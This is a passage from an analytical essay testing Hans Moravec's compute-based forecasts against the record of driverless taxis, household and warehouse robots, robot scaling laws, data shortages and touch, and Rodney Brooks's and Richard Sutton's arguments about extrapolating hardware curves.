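Between the races and the taxis, neural networks replaced most hand-written vision programs. AlexNet, which started the change in 2012, uses about 1.4 billion operations per picture. A car with eight cameras, each taking 30 pictures a second, would need

8 × 30 × 1.4 billion ≈ 340 billion operations a second

to run it on every picture. That is nearly 70 times the power of Seegrid's 2007 computer, counting each operation as one instruction. Training AlexNet took about 5 × 10^17 operations. Seegrid's computer would have needed three years for this, while two graphics cards did it in less than a week. Here Moravec's argument about hardware fits well, because faster machines let researchers use a method that had been too expensive to try at that size.

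But a powerful onboard computer was not enough to produce a car that could drive alone. In 2019 Tesla began fitting its cars with a computer rated at 144 trillion 8-bit operations a second, more than Moravec's estimate for an entire human brain, but drivers still had to supervise. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) reports in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that Tesla's taxi service in Austin began in 2025 with about 30 cars and an employee in the front passenger seat. By October Tesla had reported at least seven accidents. In December there were confused reports of cars driving without the employee, but paying customers still rode with an employee in the car.

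At the start of 2026 Waymo was far ahead of its competitors. It ran taxis with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and had promised to add five more US cities that year. Brooks cites an August 2025 estimate that adds up to about 1,800 cars. Zoox, owned by Amazon, offered free rides in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. Cruise, once the leader, closed in 2024 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian who had just been hit by another vehicle.

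Waymo does not publish the speed of its onboard computers, so we can't infer from its lead over Tesla how much computing power driving requires. That lead could also come from other differences between the companies. Waymo uses laser scanners and detailed maps and opens its service one area at a time, whereas Tesla relies mainly on cameras.

When a Waymo car can't resolve a situation, it contacts a remote worker, who can tell it where to go without steering it directly. Brooks writes that people believe this happens every few miles, though the companies do not publish the rate. Waymo also pays gig workers about $20 to close a door that a passenger has left open. Moravec thought that customers would accept only robots that ran for six months without trouble, a requirement Waymo avoided by keeping people on call.

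A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed the weakness of having cars ask people for help. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, sometimes after asking a person to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived together that people could not answer them all quickly enough, and some cars blocked junctions while they waited. A faster onboard computer would not have helped unless Waymo had also trusted the cars to decide for themselves. Waymo has since said that it will let them act more decisively in power cuts.

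Other failures come from not understanding a scene. Brooks describes a Waymo that tried three times to squeeze past a delivery truck outside his house while a nine-foot load hung out over the road. He stood in front of the car to stop it. He argues that a human driver would have seen what was happening and turned round.

Brooks predicted in 2018 that no US city would have a driverless taxi service that let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo's service in San Francisco looked and felt like one, eight years early, though he did not count it fully because of the remote workers. His objection is fair if the question is whether the machine drives entirely alone. The service is still a major success for the passenger and for anyone judging how far robot navigation has come since the Cart.

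### The four generations of robots

Moravec expected useful robots to arrive in four generations, each with the computing power of a more advanced animal. Moravec (1991) gave a decade for each in *The Universal Robot*. The MIPS figures for the last three come from his later articles.

| Comparison | MIPS | Decade | What the robot would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 1,000 (1991), 5,000 (2000), 20,000 (2008) | 2000–2010 | Simple chores, with a separate program for each |
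| Mouse | 100,000 | 2010–2020 | Learn from signals of success and failure |
| Monkey | 5 million | 2020–2030 | Rehearse tasks in a simulation of its surroundings |
| Human | 100 million | 2030–2040 | Reason and generalise |

The lizard-level robot is more than 15 years overdue. In 1991 Moravec expected it to clean bathrooms, tune car engines and cook gourmet meals. In 2008 he still thought a person-sized robot able to do almost any simple chore might exist by 2010. He had raised his estimate of the computing power required twentyfold since 1991, but the hardware still arrived on time, with a few expensive desktop computers already reaching 50,000 MIPS by 2008.

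Moravec was right about robot vacuum cleaners. In 2000 he imagined one that would map a home, clean when needed, and return to a dock to recharge and empty its dust. Vacuum cleaners that map rooms went on sale around 2010, and self-emptying ones followed in 2018. The Epoch AI report *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) puts the combined market for cleaning and lawn-mowing robots at $10 billion. But Moravec expected these machines to lead quickly to household robots with arms, and that step has proved much harder.

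Rivière and Denain found that robots were delivering food in several cities, moving goods in warehouses and inspecting remote equipment, while most tasks that involve handling objects were still done only in the laboratory. Moravec's first generation of robots had to both navigate and handle objects. He was therefore broadly right that better computers would let robots navigate, though it took longer than he expected, but he was wrong that the same computers would soon let them do housework.

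Developers now train robots by trial and error and in simulation, which Moravec expected from later generations of robots, at the mouse and monkey stages. Rivière and Denain mention one company, SkildAI, that trains its models on simulations of many different robot bodies. Moravec correctly predicted that robots would learn by simulation in the 2020s, but the robots that do so still can't reliably do the chores he expected of the first generation in 2010.

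In 2008 Moravec wrote that he would be proved wrong if people found animal or human skills that robots could not acquire even with enough computing power to match the whole brain. This test is still open at the human level, because matching the brain may take far more than the 10^14 operations a second he estimated. His more specific claim, that 20,000 MIPS would be enough for the first generation of robots to do simple chores, has failed. Jetson Thor has about 26,000 times that computing power at 8-bit precision. Either his estimate for chores was far too low, or robots lacked something other than computing power.

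## Robot manipulation: computing power, data and hands

Moravec's timetable failed most clearly in manipulation, the handling of objects with grippers or hands. The leading manipulation robots now learn from examples, so training compute and data may matter more than the speed of the onboard computer.

### What robots can do with objects in 2026

Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse robots pick goods successfully more than 99% of the time, possibly 99.9%. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed robot arm, handles books, bottles and bags of sweets at close to human speed and calls for a person when it can't manage an item. Its job stays the same all day, and Amazon can design the warehouse around it. Robots do worse as the task or surroundings vary more.

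| Task | Best reported success | Success with new objects or places |
|---|---|---|
| Picking varied goods in a warehouse | over 99% | Thousands of object types |
| Folding towels for commercial laundries | 99% | Uniform items only |
| Sorting packages on a conveyor belt | about 95% over one hour | Not shown |
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 95% | 50 new items in a new home |
| Folding harder clothes, such as jeans | 75% | Limited |
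| Threading shoelaces through eyelets | 83% | Not shown |
| Household challenges, such as using a key | 52% on average | Mostly not shown |
| Assembling flat-pack furniture | Fragments of the task only | Not shown |

Long chores are hard partly because each step adds another chance of failure. A robot that completes each step 95% of the time finishes a ten-step chore only about 60% of the time. Rivière and Denain think a $20,000 robot would find a large market if it folded laundry and cleaned with over 90% reliability. For a ten-step chore, that requires about 99% reliability at each step, unless the robot notices and corrects its mistakes.

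Rivière and Denain think the main bottleneck is transfer, the ability to cope with new objects, places and tasks. Physical Intelligence, a company that trains robot models, showed a robot unlocking a door and a lockbox. The robot turned the key to the right angle without looking at the keyhole, so it had probably learned to open those two locks rather than to use keys in general.

Robots fail about 88% of household tasks, according to Stanford's AI Index (reported in Ticong, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*). The success rates in the table are much higher, but most come from developers who chose the task and often the room.

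### Robot models use little training compute

Epoch AI fitted trend lines to the training compute of robot manipulation models and of the largest AI models of any kind. In August 2025, the trend for manipulation models was at about 1% of the trend for the largest models. Individual manipulation models from 2024 and 2025 were even further behind.

| Model | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of Grok 4's compute |
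|---|---|---|---|
| π0 (October 2024) | Physical Intelligence | 6.1 × 10^22 | 0.01% |
| π0.5 (April 2025) | Physical Intelligence | 6.1 × 10^22 | 0.01% |
| GR00T-N1.5 (June 2025) | Nvidia | 5.8 × 10^23 | 0.12% |
| Largest 2025 manipulation model in the data | Meta AI, adapting Nvidia's Cosmos | 1.4 × 10^24 | 0.3% |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | xAI | 5.0 × 10^26 | 100% |

Most of the compute in the robot rows was used before any training on movement. Developers usually start from a model already trained on images and text, and Epoch AI includes all the compute used to train that model. The largest robot-specific training effort Epoch AI found, for GR00T-N1.5, took about 10^23 FLOP, or one five-thousandth of Grok 4's total.

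Epoch AI doesn't count the compute developers use to produce training data. Nvidia generated some of the data for an earlier GR00T model with its Cosmos video models, the largest of which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Even with that compute included, the total would be less than 1% of Grok 4's. Epoch AI also omitted many robot models, including Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, because it could not estimate their compute well enough.

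According to Epoch AI's trend line, the compute of leading manipulation models grew about 4.5-fold a year from 2018 to 2025. Language models grew at close to the same rate, so robot models still use less compute by roughly the same factor.

Epoch AI's survey ended in July 2025. Since then, the company Generalist AI has trained robot models on far more data than earlier developers used, starting with the model described in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (2025). Generalist reports that its next model, GEN-1, used more compute but doesn't give the total, so outsiders can't tell whether the gap has narrowed.

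### What the unused compute implies

Several companies that build strong robot models, including Google DeepMind and Nvidia, also train much larger models for other purposes, so they could devote more compute to robots. Epoch AI infers that they can't yet use it effectively, and suggests scarce robot data and hardware constraints as reasons.

Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law shows how a shortage of data could have this effect. In the law, a larger model reduces one part of the avoidable error and more data reduces another. If a robot developer has so little data that the second part makes up nine tenths of the avoidable error, even an infinitely large model would remove only the other tenth.

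This is a good explanation, but it does not prove that more compute would fail, because nobody has published a robot training run at Grok 4's scale. Robots must also react quickly, which gives developers another reason to keep models small. The blogger ameliakmichael notes that π0 builds on a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters and Figure's Helix on one with 7 billion. If a larger model would respond too slowly on the robot's own computer, the low training compute partly reflects a shortage of onboard compute, and Moravec's explanation still holds in a different form.

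Epoch AI also warns of a "compute overhang", meaning that developers already have far more compute than robot training can use. If someone solved the data problem, they could scale up robot models about a hundredfold without waiting for better chips.

### Scaling laws from robot experiments

Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, tried to measure how much robots gain from more data, larger models and more compute. They searched 327 papers for experiments that varied one of these and recorded the success rate. For each experiment with at least three measurements, they fitted the formula

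error rate = (*A* / *X*)^α + *E*

where *X* is the amount of data, the number of parameters or the compute, and *E* is the error that would remain however large *X* became. A larger α means faster improvement. The last column of the table gives the increase in *X* that would halve the part of the error above *E*.

| What increases | Fitted curves | Mean α | Increase needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
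| Data, all tasks | 131 | 0.276 | 12 times |
| Data, tasks seen in training | 15 | 0.389 | 6 times |
| Data, unseen tasks | 27 | 0.155 | 87 times |
| Parameters | 34 | 0.246 | 17 times |
| Compute | 24 | 0.141 | 136 times |

The difference between seen and unseen tasks fits what Rivière and Denain found about transfer. Making a robot better at one familiar job takes a few times more data, while getting it to handle unfamiliar jobs may take close to a hundred times more.

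Even at the faster rates, high reliability requires a huge amount of data. The median best success rate in the experiments was 70%, and raising it to 99% means cutting the error thirtyfold. If *E* is zero, that takes about 6,000 times as much data at the rate for seen tasks and over 200,000 times as much at the average rate. At the rate for unseen tasks, it takes more than three billion times as much, which no company will collect. Either robots will need better methods, or the fitted rates are too pessimistic.

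The rates are uncertain enough for that to be possible. Sartor and Thompson's summary uses median exponents instead of means, which raises the compute needed to halve the error from 136 times as much to 736 times. The formula has three adjustable numbers, so it can usually pass exactly through three measurements whether or not the relation is real. Sartor and Thompson also analysed only the 87% of curves with exponents between zero and one in size, which excludes experiments where extra resources made the robot worse.

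The evidence on compute is particularly weak. All 24 compute curves come from a single paper, which tested how success changed as training continued for more passes through the same data. It does not show what would happen if a developer increased compute, model size and data together, as language-model developers do. The paper's largest run used about 10^19 FLOP, roughly one fifty-thousandth of the compute used to train GR00T-N1.5.

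Sartor and Thompson conclude that robot performance improves faster with scale than language performance does. For compute, they compare their exponent of 0.141 with one of 0.050 for language models. This comparison does not show which field benefits more from compute, because the robot exponent describes failed tasks and the language exponent describes prediction loss. A small fall in prediction loss can bring a large change in success at tasks.

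### Laboratory results of 2025 and 2026

Companies have since run larger experiments, but most measured prediction error, which is how far a model's predictions of the next hand movements are from the actual movements in recordings it did not train on. Testing real robots takes much longer. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, published by It Can Think, explains that these tests require hardware and that someone must reset the scene after each attempt. To be 95% confident that a robot fails less than 1% of the time, a tester needs about 300 attempts in a row without a failure.

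In November 2025, Generalist published results for GEN-0, which was trained on 270,000 hours of data from people and devices handling objects. The company varied model size, the amount of data and computing power. A model with 1 billion parameters stopped improving early in training, while models with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. This is direct evidence that computing power can become the limit once a developer has enough data.

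Generalist also pretrained models on different amounts of data and then trained each on 16 sets of practical tasks. More pretraining data reduced the prediction error on all 16 sets, following a power law. It also raised the average success rate on real robots, as measured by evaluators who did not know which model they were watching.

Generalist's experiments do not support the claim it announced with these results, that robotics was "no longer limited by data". If prediction error keeps falling as the company adds data, data is still one of the limits on performance. Generalist also found that the quality and variety of the recordings mattered more than their volume.

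Based on Generalist's figures, collecting the data seems to have taken longer than training on it. The company's systems could process 6.85 years of recordings in a day, so one pass through 270,000 hours, or about 31 years, would take four and a half days. Collecting that much at 10,000 hours a week, the rate Generalist reported at the time, would take half a year. The comparison is approximate because Generalist does not report how many passes it made or how many chips it used.

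To test whether varied data could produce transfer, Physical Intelligence trained π0.5 on data from about 104 homes and tried it in other homes. It performed nearly as well as a comparison model trained on the test homes, though it often failed at the first attempt. Epoch AI estimates that π0.5 used the same training compute as π0, so this result did not depend on a large increase in compute. However, the estimate mostly covers the compute used to train the underlying vision-language model and would not show a change in the much smaller robot-specific part.

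In February 2026, Nvidia's researchers trained a model on 20,854 hours of first-person video, labelled with people's hand movements. *EgoScale* (2026) reports that prediction error fell by the same amount each time the hours of video doubled. The blogger davidlxu (2026), in *[Paper Notes] EgoScale*, gives the fit as 0.9983, where 1 would be perfect. According to NVIDIA (2026), the models with lower prediction error also did better on real robots. This supports using prediction error as a measure of progress in robotics, since the trend alone would show only that the model had become better at predicting people.

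This line can't continue indefinitely, because a loss that fell by the same amount with every tenfold increase in data would eventually drop below zero. The experiment varied the amount of data, so it doesn't show how quickly loss falls as compute increases.

The most impressive success rates come from GEN-1, which Generalist released in April 2026. The company trained it on more than 500,000 hours of recordings from devices that people wore on their hands, and then on about an hour of robot data for each task.

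| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

GEN-1 is strong evidence that pretraining helps, but it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from scale. Generalist increased the data and compute, but it also changed the training methods, let the model learn from its own attempts, and improved how the model runs on the robot. At Sartor and Thompson's average rate, raising the data from 270,000 to 500,000 hours would have cut GEN-0's 36% failure rate to about 30%, whereas GEN-1's failure rate was 1%. Extra compute may explain some of the difference, but better methods probably account for much of it.

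The company selected these tasks itself and acknowledges that GEN-1 does not reach 99% on every task it has tried. Independent testers have not yet shown how well it works in an ordinary home.

### Goldberg's data gap

In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, an editorial in *Science Robotics*, the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) argues that robots lack data on the scale that made language models possible. He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train large vision-language models. Robots need video combined with records of the motor commands that produced each movement. The largest such dataset he knew of, made by people operating robots remotely, contained about one year of data. At that rate of collection, he writes, a general-purpose robot would arrive in 100,000 years.

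Goldberg does not mean this as a forecast. He accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots and disputes only how soon it will happen. The Robot Report contrasts his view with that of Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who expect humanoids to perform surgery or replace factory workers within a few years.

If recordings of people count, the gap has already shrunk. *EgoDex*, a dataset of hand-tracked video, described itself as the largest of its kind with 829 hours. Generalist's 500,000 hours come to about 57 years, which reduces the gap from a factor of 100,000 to about 1,750. At 10,000 hours a week, collecting the rest would take about 1,700 years. If the total doubled every year instead, it would take 11 years. The forecast therefore depends far more on how fast collection grows than on the size of the gap today.

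Robots also may not need 100,000 years of data, the amount language models used. Nobody has shown that folding laundry requires that much. Robot developers can use knowledge from existing vision-language models, so a robot does not have to learn what a teapot looks like from its own data.

The quantity of robot data is a poor measure of its usefulness, because general-purpose robots need data from a variety of tasks, objects and places. Ambi Robotics, a company that Goldberg co-founded, collected 22 years of robot data in four years while its machines sorted over 100 million packages. By Goldberg's measure, that is 22 times as much as the largest dataset from remotely operated robots, but sorting packages teaches a robot little about cooking.

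Goldberg wants companies to collect data from robots that already do useful work. They would first combine learning with older engineering methods, such as explicit geometry and motion planning, to make robots reliable enough to sell. Those robots would then collect data for learning related skills. Ambi used this approach to move from sorting packages to stacking them. Goldberg has a commercial interest in the plan, but it addresses a real difficulty, because robots can't collect data from ordinary work until someone uses them.

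### Brooks on touch

Brooks (2025) argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that companies are collecting the wrong kind of data. Figure and Tesla had both announced plans to train humanoids on video of people using their hands. Video does not record what the fingers feel, and more computing power can't recover that information.

Brooks begins with earlier successes of machine learning. Speech recognisers learned from sound that engineers had first split into short frames and frequency bands, using methods from telephone research that kept what a listener needs. Image classifiers were built to recognise a feature wherever it appears in an image, and language models receive text already divided into tokens. In each case, people had long experience of recording and transmitting the signal for other people. Brooks points out that nobody has comparable methods for storing and replaying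 touch.

He then presents evidence that people rely on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light touch, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. In an experiment at Umeå University, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After the researchers anaesthetised her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long.

The match experiment shows that touch makes people faster and surer, but not that dexterity is impossible without it, because the participant did light the match. She also still had feeling in the rest of her hand and a lifetime of practice with touch, so the experiment can't show how well a robot could learn from vision alone.

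Physical Intelligence soon provided a more relevant test, using household challenges for robots that Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks, had published. Holson had thought several of the 15 challenges would require force sensing. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, he says the company completed 11 of them within about three months using cameras alone. Its robots turned keys and spread peanut butter. A wrist camera can show rubber fingers bending and bread sinking under a knife, and a model can learn to estimate the force from those images.

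This result seriously weakens the claim that robots need touch for such tasks. It is weaker evidence that robots can do them reliably, because the average success rate was only about 52%. Holson warned that the robot might fail with a different table, different lighting or another sock, and that each step towards generality seems to require about ten times as much data. He still shortened his forecast for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six.

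Robot hands are a separate problem. Two parallel fingers have been the most common design since the 1960s, and Brooks writes that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work. Having a person operate a robot can show whether its body or its program is the limit. Physical Intelligence's robots learned from people who performed the tasks by remote control, so the grippers and arms were good enough for those tasks. Where skilled operators succeed and the program fails, the program needs improving before the hands do. Tasks that operators can't do, such as finding keys in a pocket by feel, may well require better hands and touch sensors.

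Brooks also doubts that robots are learning the right thing. Most learn a policy, which maps what the sensors detect now to what the robot should do now. He suspects that people instead follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He may be right, but he cites no experiment that compares the two approaches on a robot.

### Turning compute into data

A remotely operated robot can produce at most 24 hours of data a day. Simulation removes that limit, because a developer can get more data by running more simulated robots. Computing power can therefore help relieve the shortage of data.

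Training in simulation works well for walking. Ai, Dai and colleagues trained a single program on about 1,000 different simulated legged bodies, and it controlled real robots without further training. Goldberg agrees that simulation is good enough for walking, flying and even backflips.

He considers simulation unreliable for manipulation because the outcome depends on tiny details of contact. Fingertips and objects deform slightly, and friction varies with microscopic roughness. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Running an inaccurate simulation more times does not correct its physics. Better computers would help only if the developer also knew the right equations and material properties, or could vary them enough to cover real conditions.

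Rivière and Denain describe one exception, a SkildAI robot pretrained in simulation that put wireless earphones into their charging case. It corrected misaligned earphones, although magnets in the case probably helped. The robot was at least three times slower than a person, and SkildAI did not show it handling other objects.

Video is another possible source of data. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, but a flat image does not give precise finger positions in three dimensions, and he does not expect researchers to solve that soon. Nvidia and Generalist avoided the problem by using recordings with hand movements already labelled or measured. Their results suggest that his doubts about human video are too broad, but do not show that existing internet video would work as well. Someone also still has to pay people to make the new recordings.

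Developers could also train a video model to predict what happens when a robot acts, and let the robot practise inside it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that some video models are beginning to learn how the physical world works, but that their use in physical settings is still at an early stage. Part of Brooks's objection also applies here, since a model trained on images has to infer forces from their visible effects.

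### Help from stronger general models

General AI models might also improve robots without a separate effort to scale up robot training. Much of the world's training compute already goes into these models, so if much of their ability transferred to robots, progress in robotics would follow the trend in computing power more closely.

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at Anthropic in which language models without robot training controlled a simulated arm in a kitchen. After each movement, the model received new images and force-sensor readings. The best model completed 5.5% of the tasks, and several completed none. Newer models were generally better than older ones at reaching and grasping objects, even when they did not complete the task.

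The models did much better when they gave instructions to a separate program already trained to move the arm. But their supervision made the program slightly worse at tasks it could do alone, and the strongest models helped only with tasks it could not do alone. Across all the robot bodies in the main benchmark, the combined score rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for the later Mythos Preview. The models improved even though nobody had trained them to control robots, but the test did not measure how much of the improvement came from additional compute.

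Speed remains a serious obstacle to direct control. Berman and colleagues paused the simulation while each model decided what to do. Balancing a legged robot in real time would take about 83 decisions a second, but the models made fewer than one every two seconds. A fixed arm can wait longer between movements, so slow decisions matter less for many kinds of manipulation.

A stronger general model might help more by improving how people train robots. ameliakmichael suggests it could build more accurate simulations, extract hand movements from existing video or invent better training methods. Progress could then come suddenly, and earlier than a forecast based on the current rate of robot data collection would predict. The argument is plausible, but there is little sign of such a jump so far. The blogger concedes that coding agents are very useful in related work but have not yet greatly accelerated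 robotics, and that robots may need data that people can collect only slowly in the real world.

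## Objections to forecasting from hardware curves

A forecaster who extends a curve for computing power assumes that the curve will continue, that AI will follow it, and that the world will change soon after AI does. Critics have attacked all three assumptions. The most persistent is Rodney Brooks, who directed MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded the robot vacuum maker iRobot. Since 2018 he has published his own forecasts with dates attached, so we can check his judgement as well as his arguments.

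### Exponentialism

In MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017), Brooks complained that many people suffer from "exponentialism". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Computing power grew exponentially because of particular physical and economic conditions.
2. Such conditions end, sometimes suddenly.
3. Progress in AI also depends on things that have never followed such a curve.
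4. Therefore we can't assume that the hardware curve will continue, and even if it does, we can't read the future of AI from it.

Brooks attributes Moore's law to the fact that a circuit only has to show whether a charge is present. This stays clear as the parts shrink, until they hold so few electrons that quantum effects take over. Most technologies lack this advantage. A battery, for example, stores less energy when it is halved in size.

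His example for premise 2 is the iPod. When he was raising money for his laboratory, he showed sponsors how much storage they could get in an iPod for up to $400: 10 gigabytes in 2002 and 160 in 2007. Extending the trend to 2017 gave 160,000 gigabytes, but the best iPhone that year had 256 and cost far more than $400. Once a device could hold any reasonable person's music, photos and videos, there was no economic reason to add more.

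His extrapolation is steeper than his own figures support. Four doublings in five years would give about 41,000 gigabytes by 2017, which is still 160 times too high. More importantly, growth stopped in one product while storage kept getting cheaper, and in 2017 $400 still bought several thousand gigabytes of ordinary hard disk. The example therefore does little to weaken forecasts of what a dollar buys, such as Moravec's. It is more relevant to forecasts of onboard compute, because a manufacturer may stop paying for faster computers once its robots do their jobs.

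Brooks also thought chips were reaching their limit. In *A Better Lesson* (2019), he wrote that some computer architects saw the doubling time for computation on a single chip lengthening from one year to twenty. At the twenty-year rate, chips would have improved by 19% between 2017 and 2022. But Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs roughly ten times as many 16-bit operations a second as its V100, released in 2017.

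AI developers did not run short of computing power as Moore's law weakened. Transistor improvements slowed, and Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* notes that by some measures they have already stalled, but specialised circuits and larger budgets more than made up for this. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) puts the doubling time for the training compute of the largest models at about six months since 2010. At that rate, compute grows about a millionfold in ten years, compared with 32-fold if it doubled every two years.

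This is a good reply to the claim that growth was about to end, but it doesn't show that growth can continue, since budgets and specialisation have limits too. Brooks was also right about electricity, which still limits onboard compute. He noted in 2019 that the computers in self-driving cars used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 watts for a human brain.

Premise 3 concerns the step from hardware to AI. Wladawsky-Berger, a technology blogger, quotes Brooks's later definition of exponentialism as arguing without good reason that some other process will follow a law like Moore's. TechTalks' *The real "Bitter Lesson" of artificial intelligence* (2022) calls the step from Moore's law to AI progress a category mistake. That criticism was fair when forecasters had only two rising curves to compare, but researchers have since measured how error falls as compute increases. The *International AI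 Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that this relation has held across six orders of magnitude of model size. It also warns that scaling laws are "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees" and that they predict technical measures, not usefulness. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though the model had improved about as much as the scaling laws predicted.

These laws imply that developers need exponential growth in compute just to get steady improvement, not that AI improves exponentially. This makes the end of that growth more serious. In the chess figures of Thompson and colleagues, programs gain 242 rating points for each tenfold increase in computing power, which grows 38% a year, so they gain about 340 points every decade. If computing power instead grew each year by the same absolute amount as in the first year, programs would gain 165 points in the first decade and 61 in the second.

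Predicting error is also easier than predicting abilities. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) separate two versions of the scaling hypothesis. The weak version says that error falls as a power law as compute rises, and experiments can refute this claim. The strong version adds that new abilities appear unexpectedly as compute rises. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin consider the strong version unfalsifiable because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when.

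Part of the suddenness may come from scoring. Suppose a model must get all ten digits of an answer right. If it gets each digit right 80% of the time, the whole answer is right 11% of the time. At 90% per digit, that rises to 35%, and at 99%, to 90%. A forecaster who knew the accuracy per digit could have predicted the jump. But for most useful abilities, nobody knows in advance which smooth measure to track, so Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's criticism is still a serious problem for anyone trying to predict when a particular ability will appear.

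In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model how slower growth in compute would affect the time horizon, METR's measure of how long a task AI systems can complete. The horizon grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025, as did compute. In their model, better algorithms come from investment in compute, so the horizon grows at a rate proportional to that of compute. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold, the horizon would take about 1.8 times as long to double. The model assumes that AI systems can't speed up research without more compute. Its main evidence is that compute and the horizon both grew steadily over the same years, which can't show that one caused the other. Still, the model is a better way to forecast than extending the horizon trend by itself, because it makes clear what must continue for the trend to hold.

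### Whether ideas or computing power set the pace

A different objection grants that computing power will keep growing:

1. AI advances when somebody finds a method that suits the problem.
2. More computing power improves a method only as far as that method can go.
3. Nobody can tell from a hardware curve when somebody will find the next method.
4. Therefore the curve can't give a date for human-level AI.

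McCarthy made a similar argument against Moravec in 1976, and Yudkowsky made one against Cotra. The best-known reply is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argues that because a research project lasts only a few years, AI researchers repeatedly make the mistake of treating computing power as fixed and building their own knowledge of the problem into their programs. He says this always helps at first, but the gains later level off and a general method that uses far more computation overtakes these programs.

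Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" takes its examples from chess, Go, speech and vision. In a speech-recognition competition that DARPA sponsored in the 1970s, programs that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more computation. Sutton writes that two kinds of method, search and learning, seem to improve without limit as computing power grows.

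Sutton's view is consistent with AI needing ideas, since search and learning are ideas. He predicts which kind of method will work best, which weakens the objection because a forecaster can then ask when that kind will become affordable. But he gives no way to calculate the date. By his own account, search succeeded in Go about 20 years after it did in chess, and it also needed programs that learned to judge positions by playing against themselves.

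In *A Better Lesson*, his reply to Sutton, Brooks argues that general methods still depend on human ingenuity, which now goes into designing the network, choosing how to train it and collecting the data. Convolutional networks, which were the standard for labelling images, can recognise an object anywhere in a picture because people designed them to. They lacked other knowledge that people have. One network read a stop sign with pieces of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit, although people know that stop signs are red and speed-limit signs are white. Brooks argues that training it on enough labelled pictures to correct this would be another way of building knowledge in. He thinks people should count everything a method requires, including human effort and electricity.

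Rodney Brooks was right that human effort had moved elsewhere, and the evidence that better training data mattered more than better model designs supports him. But he was wrong to expect that making a network learn for itself that objects can appear anywhere in an image would raise the computation needed by many orders of magnitude. In 2020, researchers at Google tried something close to this with a Transformer, which has much less built-in knowledge of images than a convolutional network. It did worse than convolutional networks when trained on about a million pictures. With 300 million, it did at least as well and took less compute to train, which fits the pattern Sutton described.

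For forecasting, it is more useful to ask whether a lack of computing power or a lack of methods has usually held up progress. *The relationship between matter and life* (Brooks, *Nature*, 2001) gives a clear example of the former. The essential ideas behind Deep Blue, which examined 200 million moves a second, were already in a 1965 chess program that examined a few thousand. Neural networks also lacked computing power. Researchers had convolutional networks by 1979 and the standard training method by the early 1980s, but these took over computer vision only in 2012. Go programs, by contrast, lacked good enough methods. Brooks predicted in 2001 that a computer with the processing power of a brain would still not play well by brute-force search alone, and the programs that eventually beat the best players relied on learning as well as search.

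In the *Nature* article, Brooks mainly discussed why computer models of living things never work as well as the real ones. He suggested that researchers might have a few parameters wrong, their models might be too simple, they might lack computing power, or they might be missing something fundamental that nobody had yet imagined. He took the lack of computing power seriously as an explanation, noting that Garry Kasparov thought Deep Blue played as if it had a plan, although it was only searching faster than earlier versions.

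Brooks was most interested in the ingredient missing from computational descriptions of living systems, which he suggested could be a new physical property or a new piece of mathematics. He wrote that scientists who had never heard of computation would struggle to explain a working computer, even though a good mathematician of the late nineteenth century could have learned the idea in a few days. In a talk the next year, *Beyond Computation* (Brooks, 2002), he repeated that computation alone might not be enough to describe living systems.

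Part of this argument now looks wrong. Brooks thought neural networks were unlikely to work much better with five layers of artificial neurons than with the usual three, because somebody would have stumbled on the improvement by then. By his later count, the networks that succeeded in 2012 had about twelve layers. Slow computers help explain why nobody had found them sooner. A 1,000-MIPS computer of 2001 would have needed 16 years to train AlexNet. Brooks also suspected that vision programs needed an unknown mathematical principle before they could recognise objects in general, but the networks that first did this well used methods older than his article.

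His idea is more plausible for living things. The simulated worm still doesn't behave like a real one, although ordinary computers have had more than enough power to simulate it for years. The missing ingredient is therefore not computing power, though it may be only data about the worm's neurons. But nobody can rule out an ingredient that nobody has imagined, so as an objection to forecasts, the idea would count equally against all of them.

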